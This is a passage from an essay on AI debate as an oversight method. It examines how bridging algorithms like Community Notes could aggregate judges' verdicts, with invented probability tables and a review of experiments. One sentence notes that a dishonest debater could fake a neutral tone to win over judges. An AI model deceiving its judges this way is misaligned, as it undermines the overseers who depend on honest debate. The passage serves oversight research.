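Community Notes raters judge whether a note is helpful, so *Consensus Stability of Community Notes on X* (2026) describes the note intercept as perceived helpfulness. People can find a note helpful because it is true, or because it is polite and cites a source they like. Agreement between opposing camps is evidence that a note is true only to the extent that truth makes people in both camps more likely to rate it helpful.

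Suppose one camp likes a claim and the other dislikes it. The table gives invented chances that a judge from each camp accepts it:

| Judge's camp | Accepts it if true | Accepts it if false | Likelihood ratio of her acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes the claim | 90% | 70% | 1.3 |
| Dislikes the claim | 40% | 10% | 4 |

Acceptance by the judge who dislikes the claim is much stronger evidence for it than acceptance by the judge who likes it, who would probably have accepted it anyway. This is the best argument for bridging, which means requiring support from judges with opposing views. If the two judges decide independently given whether the claim is true, they are about five times as likely to both accept it if it is true as if it is false.

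With the same numbers, a system can be accurate in what it publishes but publish little. A claim passes only if both judges accept it, which happens for 36% of true claims and 7% of false ones. If half of all claims are true, 84% of those that pass are true, but 64% of the true claims never pass. *Community Notes* (2025), a study of the system in different languages, likewise argues that bridging favours topics on which users can reach consensus, and may neglect claims that are verifiably true or false but contentious. In the earlier example, note A might have been the accurate one, and the smaller camp might have rejected it because it was unwelcome.

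Agreement is weaker evidence when both camps like a claim. With the chances in the first row, acceptance by one judge from each camp has a likelihood ratio of only 1.7 to 1. For example, Americans of both parties may share a flattering false belief about their country, and a panel balanced by party would easily accept it. To catch such an error, the developer would need judges who differ in some other way, such as nationality.

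This method would give debaters different incentives from a pooled vote. With a 70/30 panel, persuading another tenth of the larger camp adds seven points to the pooled vote, while persuading another tenth of the smaller camp adds three. If the two camps count equally, either gain adds five. A debater then gains less by flattering the larger camp and more by answering the smaller camp's objections. It may also learn to sound neutral. Raters in Li and Bakker's experiment tended to describe the AI notes as less opinionated and better sourced than the human ones, and a dishonest debater can imitate a neutral tone more easily than it can produce a good source.

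### Bridging the verdicts of debates

To apply the equation to debates, a developer would replace notes with answers and ratings with verdicts. Each judge would need to hear many debates so that the algorithm could estimate her position, and each debate would need many judges. The existing experiments don't have enough of either. Carro and colleagues' human judges each read one debate. The judges in Rahman and colleagues' COVID-19 experiment heard about nine each, but the 448 sessions covered 121 claims, so each claim received fewer than four verdicts on average.

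A test like the one suggested earlier for comparing debate with consultancy, using settled factual claims that divide the two camps, would also work for evaluating bridging if it included some claims that both camps find congenial. Researchers could compute a pooled vote, a vote with equal weight for each camp, an average of log-odds and a bridged score from the same verdicts, and check which was right most often. They should separately report how often each method reaches a decision, because a bridged score that abstains on every divisive claim could look very accurate while giving a developer no help where the judges are biased.

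Abstentions would also affect training. If a developer drops every debate on which the camps split, the debaters get no feedback on the most contested questions, so how they argue those questions will depend on what they learned from other training. That may be better than training them on the larger camp's preferences, but it leaves their honesty on those questions untested.

### Questions of value

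Some disputes have no answer an experimenter could look up. Whether a city should close a street to cars depends on how much weight people give to clean air and to shopkeepers' income, even when they agree on how the closure would affect both. UK AISI's agenda lists confidence weighting, pooled judgements and discussion as open research problems, and is based on the assumption that the quality of an AI system's output is knowable in theory. That assumption holds for code but is doubtful for questions like the street closure.

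Carro and colleagues avoided such topics. They note that researchers could still measure whether a debate changes people's opinions on them, but a change wouldn't show that people were judging better. They suggest that studies of these topics would need other measures, such as bias and fairness.

Bridging is easier to defend on questions of value than on questions of fact, because agreement can be the goal itself. *Using Collective Dialogues and AI to Find Common Ground* (2025) describes a project with Israeli and Palestinian peacebuilders that applied the same equation to votes to agree or disagree with statements. The organisers used each statement's intercept, which measured agreement independently of which side people were on, to find statements that both sides supported, without having to know whether those statements were correct. But the peacebuilders had presumably already decided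 to look for common ground, so the method may find less of it among ordinary partisans.

Agreement is still an imperfect goal. The statements that pass most easily may be too vague to settle anything. For example, everyone can accept that children should be safe without agreeing on a border. Two camps can also agree at the expense of people who aren't on the panel. For much of history, opposing parties would have agreed that women shouldn't vote, and that view would have counted as common ground in a bridged score.

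Disagreement on a panel is hard to interpret without known correct verdicts. *When Two LLMs Debate, Both Think They'll Win* (2025) reports that a jury of AI judges was unanimous in only 38.3% of its decisions on debates between different models. The researchers regarded this as poor reliability, but had no expert verdicts to compare with the jury's. On a question of value, the same disagreement might mean that the judges were careless or that they reasonably had different priorities.

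The researchers based their main conclusions on a logical constraint instead. When a model debates a copy of itself, each side's chance of winning should be 50%, so two copies that both expect to win must be overconfident. Developers can check a panel's verdict on whether to close the street in a similar way, without deciding the question themselves. The verdict shouldn't change when the speakers swap places, or when the same proposal comes from the other political party. If it does, something other than the judges' values is affecting it.
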